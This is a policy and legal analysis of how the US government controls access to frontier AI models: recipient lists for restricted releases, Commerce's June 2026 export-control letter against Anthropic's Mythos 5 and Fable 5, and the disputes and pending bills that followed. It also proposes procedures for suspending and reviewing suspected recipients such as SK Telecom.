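A secret list makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but rejects the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back a developer when the president's family has invested in a competitor. Both cases are hypothetical, and the Center doesn't identify any recipient that officials have chosen or refused for political reasons. The risk is more than theoretical, however,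 because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

Leaving the choice to developers wouldn't remove favouritism, since they have customers and investors to please. Developers and the government can check each other if both record their reasons. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts when the government restricts a model.

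The third objection is delay. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.6 process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and global partners, among others. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that restricting access to America's best models would undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race.

Holding a model back from the public for a month can help defenders if they are using it in the meantime, but that benefit is lost if they have to wait too. Officials who want time to test a model can therefore limit the harm from delay by clearing the most important recipients first.

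Supporters of the informal process can also argue that it is fast, but its speed depends on how much attention a case gets. Officials and OpenAI went from a limited preview to a public launch in less than two weeks, whereas Congress may take years to write a law. However, OpenAI had experts in Washington and a launch that the whole industry was watching. A Korean utility far down a list of recipients has neither, and without a deadline it could wait indefinitely for a decision.

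### What three bills would change

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their main provisions concern the models, so the proposals would mostly affect recipients indirectly.

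| Proposal | Distinctive provision | Likely effect on who may receive a model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Could let the regulator limit the first recipients, if approval can carry conditions |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Officials might learn of planned recipients earlier |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Little direct effect unless the government blocks the model |

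The MONITOR Act's effect on a restricted-access programme would depend largely on what counts as a release. If giving a model to 50 chosen companies is a release, the developer would need approval before any of them got access. If only a public launch counts, the developer could keep choosing early recipients much as it does now. A developer with approval for a model could still face an objection to one customer.

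The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This might make developers more careful about whom they give access to, but the liability doesn't clearly cover diversion, in which the recipient uses the model as the recipient intends. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. By then, developers would probably have given recipients several more generations of models under whatever informal process exists.

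Any of these laws could improve that process by stating who approves a recipient, on what grounds and by when, and how a refused company can appeal. The Center for American Progress described the earlier FRONTIER Act as an early attempt to address some of these issues.

### A protocol for the list

A developer can set up an orderly process without waiting for Congress to act or for the framework to be published. It should agree the following steps with officials before they disagree about a particular recipient.

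1. *Submit legal names and owners.* Each entry should identify the company that will sign the contract, any affiliates whose staff will use the model, and the owners up to the top. It should also give the developer's ratings for ties and security, the model and tier, and the planned start date.
2. *Get the answer in writing.* The answer should come from a named official who can speak for the agencies involved, and should refer to a numbered and dated version of the list. "The list looks fine" in a phone call is no use when two people later remember different lists.
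3. *Report additions before access begins.* The developer's system should refuse to activate an account whose name isn't on the current version. This would have prevented the dispute over the late additions to Anthropic's list.
4. *Set a deadline for objections.* Ten working days seems reasonable, with one extension of the same length for names that officials identify in writing.

An entry for an invented applicant might look like this:

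| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal entity | Harbour Networks Ltd, with its registration number and Singapore address |
| Owners | A Singapore family trust (70%); public shareholders (30%), none above 5% |
| Ties | Separable: 12 engineers in Shenzhen, who will have no access |
| Security | Strong: outside test in September, no open critical findings |
| Access requested | Offensive testing tier, 20 named users in Singapore, from 1 February |

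This entry lets officials object to something specific. If the agencies have evidence about the Shenzhen office, they can ask for proof that the office can't access the findings. If they have doubts about the trust, they can ask who benefits from it. An objection should at least name the kind of problem and state whether a condition would solve it. Officials who can't reveal this should say so and offer to brief the developer's staff who hold security clearances.

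The developer and the government also have to agree on what happens if the government doesn't answer by the deadline. If a recipient's foreign ties are weak, the developer could go ahead once the deadline passes, since the law doesn't require approval. If the ties are separable, the developer should wait for an explicit answer. A recipient that needs help urgently can meanwhile have an approved security firm run the model and deliver the results.

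Applicants should know that their details will go to the US government. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* that prospective trusted partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. A foreign carrier may need its own government's consent, or may prefer a results-only service to sharing its engineers' names. The developer can make this easier by first sending officials the number and location of users, and sending names only if asked.

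Even when everyone follows the protocol, a written answer may not be final, because the executive order leaves the agencies' other powers intact and new intelligence can change an official's mind about a company that passed in May. The developer should ask officials to send later concerns through the same contact, naming the recipient and saying how urgent the request is. It can then pause that recipient's account while it checks, which is far less disruptive than withdrawing the model from everyone.

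## How the US government can order access to stop

Officials who don't want to depend on a developer's cooperation can use export law. The fastest tool is the "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. On 12 June 2026, such a letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence. Commerce had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and no court has decided whether it can. The most doubtful step in Commerce's argument is the claim that answering a prompt exports the model. The letter was also far too broad for a concern about one carrier, SK Telecom, and the White House had already addressed that concern by asking Anthropic to drop the company.

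### How an "is informed" letter works

Most export controls are public rules that bind every company. An "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it:

1. Officials at Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conclude that an item could reach a dangerous user.
2. Commerce writes privately to a company that supplies the item, naming the item and the transactions that now need a licence.
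3. The company has to stop those transactions as soon as it gets the letter. If it carries on, it risks fines and prosecution.
4. The company can apply for licences. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications along with Commerce.
5. The requirement lasts until Commerce changes or withdraws it.

Commerce can issue the letter quickly because it doesn't have to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. The letter usually has a narrow target. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. The chip designer Nvidia received some in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

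### What the letter of 12 June required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, required the company to get an "individually-validated license", which Commerce grants case by case, before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg story, quotes the passage. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

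In US export law, a foreign person is roughly any individual who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The letter therefore covered a Brazilian student in Boston, a British hospital and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not clearly cover a Chinese company's US-incorporated subsidiary if its staff were American, although an ownership check would identify that subsidiary as foreign-owned.

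Lutnick gave little explanation. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if Lutnick stated the risk that the law requires but offered no evidence for it. Neither outlet reported that he mentioned SK Telecom.

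The letter left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no safe way to serve only them. An internet address may show that a user is in Texas, but not whether the user is a citizen. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, so Anthropic would certainly have misjudged some users' citizenship, and each mistake could have broken the law. Mythos 5 went only to organisations that Anthropic knew by name, but many of them employ foreign engineers, so the same problem arose there. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to indicate that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Such data would make it easier to obey a similar order without shutting out everyone.

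### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, BIS may inform a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of an item when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. These countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. According to the text on FindLaw, it allows Commerce to set interim controls, for example by telling a company that it now needs a licence. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

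That wording is Commerce's best support for acting by letter, but the power extends only to technology that the government has identified through a regular interagency process. The president leads this process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, and it must include a notice and comment period. Officials could hardly have completed it in the three days between the models' release and the letter. They might rely on an earlier finding about AI in general, but Commerce hasn't pointed to one.

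The military-intelligence provision has no such condition. To defend the letter under it, Commerce would have to establish four things:

- The models are items that the export rules cover.
- Giving a foreigner access to a hosted model exports the model.
- That access creates an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in one of the listed countries.
- No exception applies.

Anthropic never challenged the letter in court and Commerce hasn't published its reasoning, so outside lawyers have had to reconstruct both sides of the argument.

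### Whether a model is controlled technology

Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers a model's weights the cleanest fit for this definition, since they are the technology itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) objects that Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves, which Commerce had never done, and didn't identify any other item that the models are needed to develop, produce or use.

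This objection can probably be overcome. Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the export rules, including those that aren't on any control list, and a file of weights on an American server is very likely software, technology or both. Commerce had already claimed authority over the weights of some closed models in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), although the Trump administration never enforced that rule. Commerce's bigger difficulty is that Anthropic's customers don't receive the weights.

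### Whether answering a prompt is a release

For a user abroad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sent the model out of the country. For a foreigner inside the United States, it would rely on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an American firm shows controlled chip designs to an Iranian engineer in Texas, the law treats that as an export to Iran.

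Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reason to doubt that a prompt and a reply amount to a release of technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sends and receives text without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code.

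BIS has also long held that remote use of hosted software isn't normally an export. Mayer Brown says companies rely on three BIS advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that Commerce didn't already have this power.

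Commerce could reply that an agency can change its mind about an advisory opinion, and that these opinions dealt with ordinary computing services, not a service that writes working exploits on request. It could add that a pending bill is weak evidence, since legislators may only want to settle a doubt. But an agency would normally be expected to explain why it abandoned a view it had held for 17 years, and there is no sign that Lutnick did.

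### The argument from distillation

According to the Harvard essay, Commerce will probably argue that access to a model amounts to a release, because a user who collects enough of the model's answers can train a rival model on them, a process called distillation. Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese developers would support that argument.

The essay answers by comparing chats to object code, the form of software that computers run and people mostly can't read. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the readable form that programmers write, but not object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, a chat shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

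The comparison is useful but imperfect. Reverse engineering is slow and requires expertise, whereas US agencies say that Chinese companies have distilled American models on an industrial scale. The exclusion for object code also applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export.

The distillation argument is also weaker because it is too broad. Someone who asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet hasn't copied the model. The argument could support a limit on bulk use, but hardly a ban on foreigners asking even one question. It would also apply to every strong hosted model, but Commerce restricted only Anthropic's.

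### Rozenshtein's theory of outputs

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that the export may be the model's answer rather than the model itself, which would avoid the problem of release. If Mythos 5 writes an exploit for a user in Berlin, the exploit has plainly left the country. It may also count as technology if it is information necessary to develop or use something else the rules cover, such as software for conducting cyberattacks.

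The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their outputs, and didn't specify which controlled items the outputs would help anyone build. Answers the model hasn't yet written are also only potentially available, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

The theory fits Mythos 5 much better than Fable 5. Recipients use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and writing exploits is one of its intended uses. Fable 5 passes such requests to a weaker model, and most of its answers are unrelated to hacking. Rozenshtein therefore thinks a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards don't work, which Anthropic disputes. A rule against giving foreigners exploit code would have been easier to defend than a rule against giving them any answer.

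### Diversion risk and published information

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence. But it considers it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. Such a requirement covers transactions with more than nine-tenths of humanity, which are hard to describe as "specific exports". Commerce could answer that diversion often happens through friendly countries, so a control on China alone would miss a front company in Singapore. That is a fair point, but it justifies licences only for some customers outside China.

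Anthropic could also have invoked § 734.7, which exempts published information and software from the export rules. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible because Fable 5 was generally available, but it seems weaker than the argument about release. Anthropic had published a service, not the model behind it, and each answer went to a single user, while Mythos 5 was never public.

### The best case for Commerce

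Commerce's case is strongest for Mythos 5 alone. Anthropic had held the unfiltered model back from the public because of what it could do, the model's outputs include working exploits, and Congress expressly allowed interim controls by letter. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) adds the main policy argument, that a government can't take back a capability once it has spread. Officials who wait for proof that a model gives adversaries something new may act too late.

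Hoefer contrasts this with an "incremental-risk" view, on which a control is worthwhile only if the model adds to what adversaries can already get elsewhere. Anthropic argued this way about Fable 5, saying that other public models could find the same flaws that were found using the bypass. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because few if any other models matched its abilities at the time.

Commerce also had a good case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who could access the weights, since handing over weights is probably a release. But Rozenshtein points out that restricting these employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. If a court had decided whether ordinary foreign users' access to Fable 5 was a release, Commerce would probably have lost.

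Treasury's sanctions powers would not have been easier to use. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the Harvard essay notes that the underlying statute protects "informational materials" and that Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### The easing of 26 June and the lifting of 30 June

Two weeks after the order, Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and Lutnick had decided that suitable safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter. Reddie quotes further exemptions for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic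 model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5.

The annex replaced a test of each user's nationality with a list of approved employers. An Indian engineer at a listed power company could use Mythos 5 again, because Commerce now relied on the company to supervise its staff. Approving employers is much closer to how a restricted-access programme vets its members.

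On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan reports that Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

| User and model | 12 June letter | After 26 June | After 30 June |
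|---|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio, Fable 5 | No licence needed, but Anthropic had shut the model off | Still shut off | Access returns |
| Brazilian student in Boston, Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Indian engineer at a listed American company, Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| German researcher at Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
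| Engineer at a Korean carrier, Mythos 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed, unless the carrier was listed | No licence needed, but Anthropic coordinates access with the government |

The Korean carrier's position shows how much influence officials kept even without a licence rule. Foreign Glasswing members no longer had to wait for access by law, but Anthropic had promised to "coordinate with the government" on it, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

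### Questions from Congress

House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical tests behind it. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, who in the administration could restore access, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies. They requested answers by 26 June, but no public reply seems to have appeared.

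Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global, he testified that the order had no interagency review and didn't need one, because "is informed" letters, unlike licences, don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments had no say in the order that cut off every hospital outside the United States, though they would have had a say in a licence for Anthropic to serve a single British hospital.

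Kessler's answer is reasonable for the military-intelligence provision, but it doesn't settle the question for § 4817, which depends on an interagency process first identifying the technology. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, Commerce's testing office.

Members of both parties were unhappy with the method. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules for all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be scrutinising the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

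Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the framework for early testing was voluntary. Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That makes the June letter a warning to other developers as well as an order to Anthropic. It also makes the unanswered legal question more important, because a developer that expects to win in court has less reason to give way.

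### The lawsuit and the November rule

The one known court challenge ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion said in its complaint that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform" (quoted in MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws.

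Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored international access. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The same thing could easily happen again, because an order that lasts 18 days will usually be over before a court can decide whether it was legal, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did.

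Commerce has not since published a rule on access to models. Its November 2026 rule on remote access covers "chips and servers", according to its announcement. Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn BIS's old position on cloud services. Commerce may have left models out because it doubts its authority over them, or because it prefers to keep using letters. Developers still can't look up which abilities would trigger an order. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical thresholds under an existing temporary control category, which would at least give every developer the same information.

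### Which tool fits a worry about one carrier

The White House and Commerce used two very different tools in June, and at least two others lay between them.

| Tool | Who is cut off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request to drop one recipient | That recipient | Works only if the developer agrees |
| "Is informed" letter about one recipient | That recipient, at one developer | Commerce must find a diversion risk, and the dispute over release remains |
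| Licence rule with a list of approved recipients, as on 26 June | Every foreign person outside the listed organisations | Harms many recipients that nobody suspects |
| Ban on all foreign persons | Every foreigner and, in practice, every American too | Harms everyone and ignores foreign-owned American companies |

If officials were worried only about SK Telecom, the request was enough. By most accounts Anthropic cut the carrier off at once, and no other customer lost access. The request also avoided the argument over what counts as an export, because a developer is free to drop a customer.

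If Anthropic had refused, the natural next step would have been a letter requiring a licence for SK Telecom. It would have resembled the letters that chip companies get about particular Chinese customers, and nobody could have objected that it stretched "specific exports" to cover the whole world. But Commerce would have had to conclude that a South Korean carrier posed an unacceptable risk of passing the model to Chinese military intelligence, so it would have needed evidence about SK Telecom as well as about what the model could do. The letter would also have applied only to Anthropic, so Commerce would have had to write to OpenAI and Google too to keep SK Telecom from using their models.

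The 12 June ban had almost no effect on SK Telecom's access, because the carrier had already lost access to Mythos Preview and the order didn't cover that model. At most, the ban stopped the carrier from later getting access to Mythos 5.

A broader order could have been justified if officials had stopped trusting Anthropic to choose foreign recipients. Dropping one carrier would not have reassured them, and they might reasonably have wanted to approve each new recipient. They could have done so by requiring a licence for foreign organisations seeking Mythos 5, with exemptions for those that had already passed a review, without restricting Fable 5. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government uses blunt measures because it has no standard process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate remedies. The letter of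 26 June suggests that Commerce was able to write a narrower order under existing law after two weeks of talks with the developer.

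## Suspending a suspected recipient and hearing its answer

When officials tell a developer that they suspect a recipient, the developer should pause its access the same day, check how the recipient used the model, hear its answer, and then decide in writing. SK Telecom apparently got no such hearing. On 17 June the carrier told NewsTomato, a Korean business news site, that neither the US government nor Anthropic had ever raised a problem with it. This is hard to reconcile with Wired's report that Anthropic had already cut off the carrier's access at the White House's request. Anthropic may have done so without giving the reason, or SK Telecom may have worded its denial narrowly.

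### From the warning to the decision

Suppose an official phones the developer on a Monday to say that Harbour Networks, the invented Singapore company with 12 engineers in Shenzhen, is suspect. The developer could take six steps:

1. *Pause access.* It disables every login and program key on the account, including any that work through a cloud company. It tells Harbour that the account is under review and doesn't accuse it of anything.
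2. *Preserve the logs.* It stops automatic deletion at once. If it normally stores traffic for 30 days, every day of delay destroys a day of evidence. It also asks Harbour to keep its own login records.
3. *Review the logs.* Staff look for scans of software that Harbour doesn't use, logins from outside Singapore and sudden jumps in volume. They also list the unpatched flaws that Harbour knows about, so that the software's makers can fix those first.
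4. *Ask the government what it can share.* The developer needs to know which legal entity is suspect, whether the problem is ownership, staff, security or misuse, how recent the information is, and what it may tell Harbour.
5. *Question the recipient.* Harbour gets written questions, five working days to answer them, and a call with someone who has the power to decide.
6. *Restore, limit or end access.* The developer decides within 30 days and sends Harbour its reasons, any conditions, and the name of a person who can review the decision.

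The log review would have been quick for SK Telecom, which had the model for only about a week. *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Korean recipients had not yet begun to use the model in practice. Anthropic hasn't said whether it checked the logs.

Clean logs don't prove that a recipient is honest, because an employee can photograph a list of flaws without sending the model a request. Unusual activity in the logs may have an innocent explanation, such as a recent merger that brought in new software. The logs are sensitive, so the developer should be careful about giving them to officials. A summary will often be enough, and officials who need more can seek a legal order.

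To avoid exposing an informant, the developer should ask the recipient about everyone with access to the findings instead of naming one engineer.

| Result of the review | Decision |
|---|---|
| Officials confused two companies, or their information is out of date | Restore access and confirm in writing that the review found no misuse |
| Staff in an adversary state could reach the findings | Restore access once a test shows that those staff can't |
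| Someone stole a login | Give results only, until the recipient has repaired its security |
| The recipient worked for an adversary state, or such a state can direct its managers | End access |
| The logs are clean and officials share nothing within 30 days | Restore access if ties are weak; give results only if they are separable |

The last row will be controversial, because officials may have good evidence that they can't share. But they can still send the developer an "is informed" letter, which at least requires them to conclude that there is a risk of diversion.

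### Why the pause should come first

A recipient that learns it is under suspicion can use the model heavily until somebody stops it. Asking questions before suspending access gives a dishonest recipient several days to do this, while an honest recipient usually loses little from a few days without the model.

Suppose a hostile recipient does 100 times as much harm in a day with access as an honest recipient suffers in a day without it. Suspending access is then worthwhile if the chance that the recipient is hostile is more than about 1%. A warning from a government with good intelligence will often meet that standard, even if most such warnings are wrong.

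If the developer's estimate of the risk never changes, the same calculation will still support a pause on the hundredth day and could justify one that never ends. The estimate should change over time. If the logs show nothing suspicious, the recipient has answered fully and officials have added no new evidence, the recipient is less likely to be hostile than it seemed on the first day. A fixed deadline makes the developer reconsider whether to continue the suspension.

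Pausing first can cause problems beyond the lost days. It can interrupt the repair of a serious flaw, so the developer should let an approved security firm finish that work. It can also warn a spy inside the recipient company. If officials want to watch the spy, they may ask the developer to leave the account open, and the developer would have to judge whether it could monitor the account closely enough.

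A pause that is easy to trigger also invites abuse, because a rival with friends in government could have the recipient cut off with a phone call. The developer could therefore let the pause lapse after two working days unless a named official confirms the concern in writing.

### Evidence that the recipient cannot see

SK Telecom had to answer a vague charge of "ties to China". It first said it couldn't confirm the facts, then denied being the carrier in question and told NewsTomato that it used no Chinese network equipment. Officials had never publicly said that equipment was the problem, so the carrier was guessing what the charge meant.

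American courts have faced this problem in reviews of foreign investment. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with two Chinese owners, to sell its wind-farm projects near a US Navy training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but didn't have to reveal the classified evidence. The ruling applies to government action against property in the United States, so it would probably not help a Korean carrier that lost access to a private company's online service.

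An unclassified summary can tell the accused company more about the allegation. Suppose the secret evidence is that an informant saw Harbour's flaw reports on a desk in a Chinese ministry on 3 May. Officials could tell Harbour that its flaw reports had leaked in the spring, probably through Shenzhen. Harbour could then check who had opened those files during those three months, without learning about the informant. Such a summary takes effort to write, and sometimes even disclosing the general subject would identify the source.

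When British courts hear secret evidence, they use special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers. They see the evidence and argue for the person excluded from the hearing, but generally can't discuss it with that person afterwards. In a 2009 case about detained terrorism suspects, the European Court of Human Rights held that the excluded person must still learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions, and that general assertions were not enough. Losing a software service is much less serious than losing one's liberty, but a company's advocate may also miss a simple explanation if they can't ask the company about the facts.

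### Getting off a list, and keeping access with conditions

A company on the Commerce Department's Entity List can ask in writing for its removal. A committee votes on the request, with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes Treasury. A majority can add a company, but removal has to be unanimous, so a single department can keep a company on the list. The company can't appeal the decision within Commerce.

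The United Nations has a more generous procedure for its sanctions list of people and groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. An independent ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the person or group asking to be removed, and makes a recommendation. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or the Security Council takes up the case.

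The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) often allows a worrying purchase under a *mitigation agreement*. The company might have to keep certain staff away from sensitive data, appoint a government-approved security officer, and pay for outside audits. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile US, whose largest shareholder is Deutsche Telekom, $60 million for breaking such an agreement. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had failed to report some of it promptly.

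| Practice | What a developer could copy | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List removal requests | A written request that a named panel has to answer | Access to the departments' evidence |
| CFIUS mitigation agreements | Excluded offices, outside audits and duties to report incidents | The power to fine, beyond whatever the contract allows |
| Unclassified summaries | Asking officials for a summary and passing it on | The power to make officials write one |
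| Special advocates and the UN ombudsperson | Paying for an independent reviewer with a security clearance | The power to make officials show the reviewer anything |

Mitigation agreements are the easiest to copy, because the developer already has a contract with the recipient and can end access if the recipient breaks it. They also suit a recipient like SK Telecom, whose known ties to China are separable. A developer shouldn't copy the Entity List's unanimity rule, because it would let one cautious executive keep an honest company out indefinitely.

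The independent reviewer would be the most valuable addition. Officials might trust a retired judge with a security clearance more than the developer's own staff, and the recipient might trust that person more than either the officials or the developer. But this works only if the government agrees to it in advance. If officials refuse, the developer should tell the recipient that it relied on evidence it couldn't examine, because implying that its own review found something would be more damaging.

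### What a wrong suspension costs

SK Telecom has more than 20 million subscribers, and its 2025 breach showed how a flaw in a carrier's systems can affect them. U.S. Forces Korea, the American military command in South Korea, warned at the time that criminals could use the stolen data to copy SIM cards, take over phone numbers, and intercept the codes that protect bank accounts. It urged customers to replace their SIMs. The command therefore had its own reasons to want the carrier's software repaired.

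SK Telecom probably lost little at first from the suspension in June 2026, because it had barely begun to use the model. The loss would grow if the suspension lasted, since attackers might find flaws that SK Telecom could have found first. The company could make up part of the loss by hiring a security firm with access to the model or by using a weaker model.

SK Telecom's reputation suffered immediately. NewsTomato's *(앤트로픽 쇼크)"파트너십 리스크에 10조 증발까지"…동맹 빛바랜 SKT* (2026) reports that by 22 June the company's shares had fallen for five trading days in a row. Its market value had dropped from more than 30 trillion won (about $20 billion) to around 20 trillion. Its New York-listed shares had fallen 28%, from a peak of $47.17 early in the month to $33.76.

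The accusation can't explain all of that. The shares had more than doubled since the start of the year, partly because investors expected the carrier's stake in Anthropic to gain value, and the order of 12 June made that stake look riskier too. People in the industry told NewsTomato that investors had become less enthusiastic about the company's AI plans. They also feared that the suspicion would make its work with American partners harder, including a data centre it is building with Amazon in Ulsan. There is no public evidence that a partner left.

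A developer can't stop officials from talking to reporters, but it can limit the harm by keeping the pause confidential, not calling it a punishment, and giving the recipient a letter that it may publish if the review finds no misuse. Anthropic got a similar document when Commerce lifted the June controls. The written withdrawal cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. SK Telecom has no comparable public document.

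### How Seoul and other allies responded

South Korea's first response was cautious. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) quotes a science ministry official who said on 14 June that the government was verifying the facts and discussing its response under the Office of National Security, which advises the president. Ministry officials were also in touch with Anthropic. This response was to the ban on all foreigners, since the Post's story about a Korean carrier came out a day later. Seoul doesn't appear to have publicly defended SK Telecom by name, although the science ministry signed its agreement with Anthropic that same week.

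Chris Ciauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, said at the company's press conference in Seoul that he was very confident the models would return in the next few days (卜, *Anthropic高管：有信心“在未来数日内”重新启用 Mythos与Fable5访问权限*). The controls lasted another 13 days, and the first 100-plus organisations to regain access were all American, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

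The EU's cybersecurity agency had lost its chance to join Glasswing, but European governments said little in public about their future access. When Axios asked in August whether allied governments could become trusted partners under the new American framework, the EU declined to comment and Britain didn't reply. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, called the American approach "volatile" and argued that it undercut global safety and governance.

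### Whether an allied government can vouch for a recipient

An ally can investigate its own companies in ways that a developer can't. South Korean police and intelligence officers, for example, can question employees and search offices. The country's science ministry also led the inquiry into SK Telecom's 2025 breach, so it probably knows more about the carrier's security than any US official does.

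In defence work, the United States relies on allied governments to confirm that a foreign contractor has the right clearance before it receives American secrets. It does this under bilateral security agreements, including one with South Korea. A similar assurance for AI models could cover a company's owners, its security and the people who would use the model, and it could have an expiry date.

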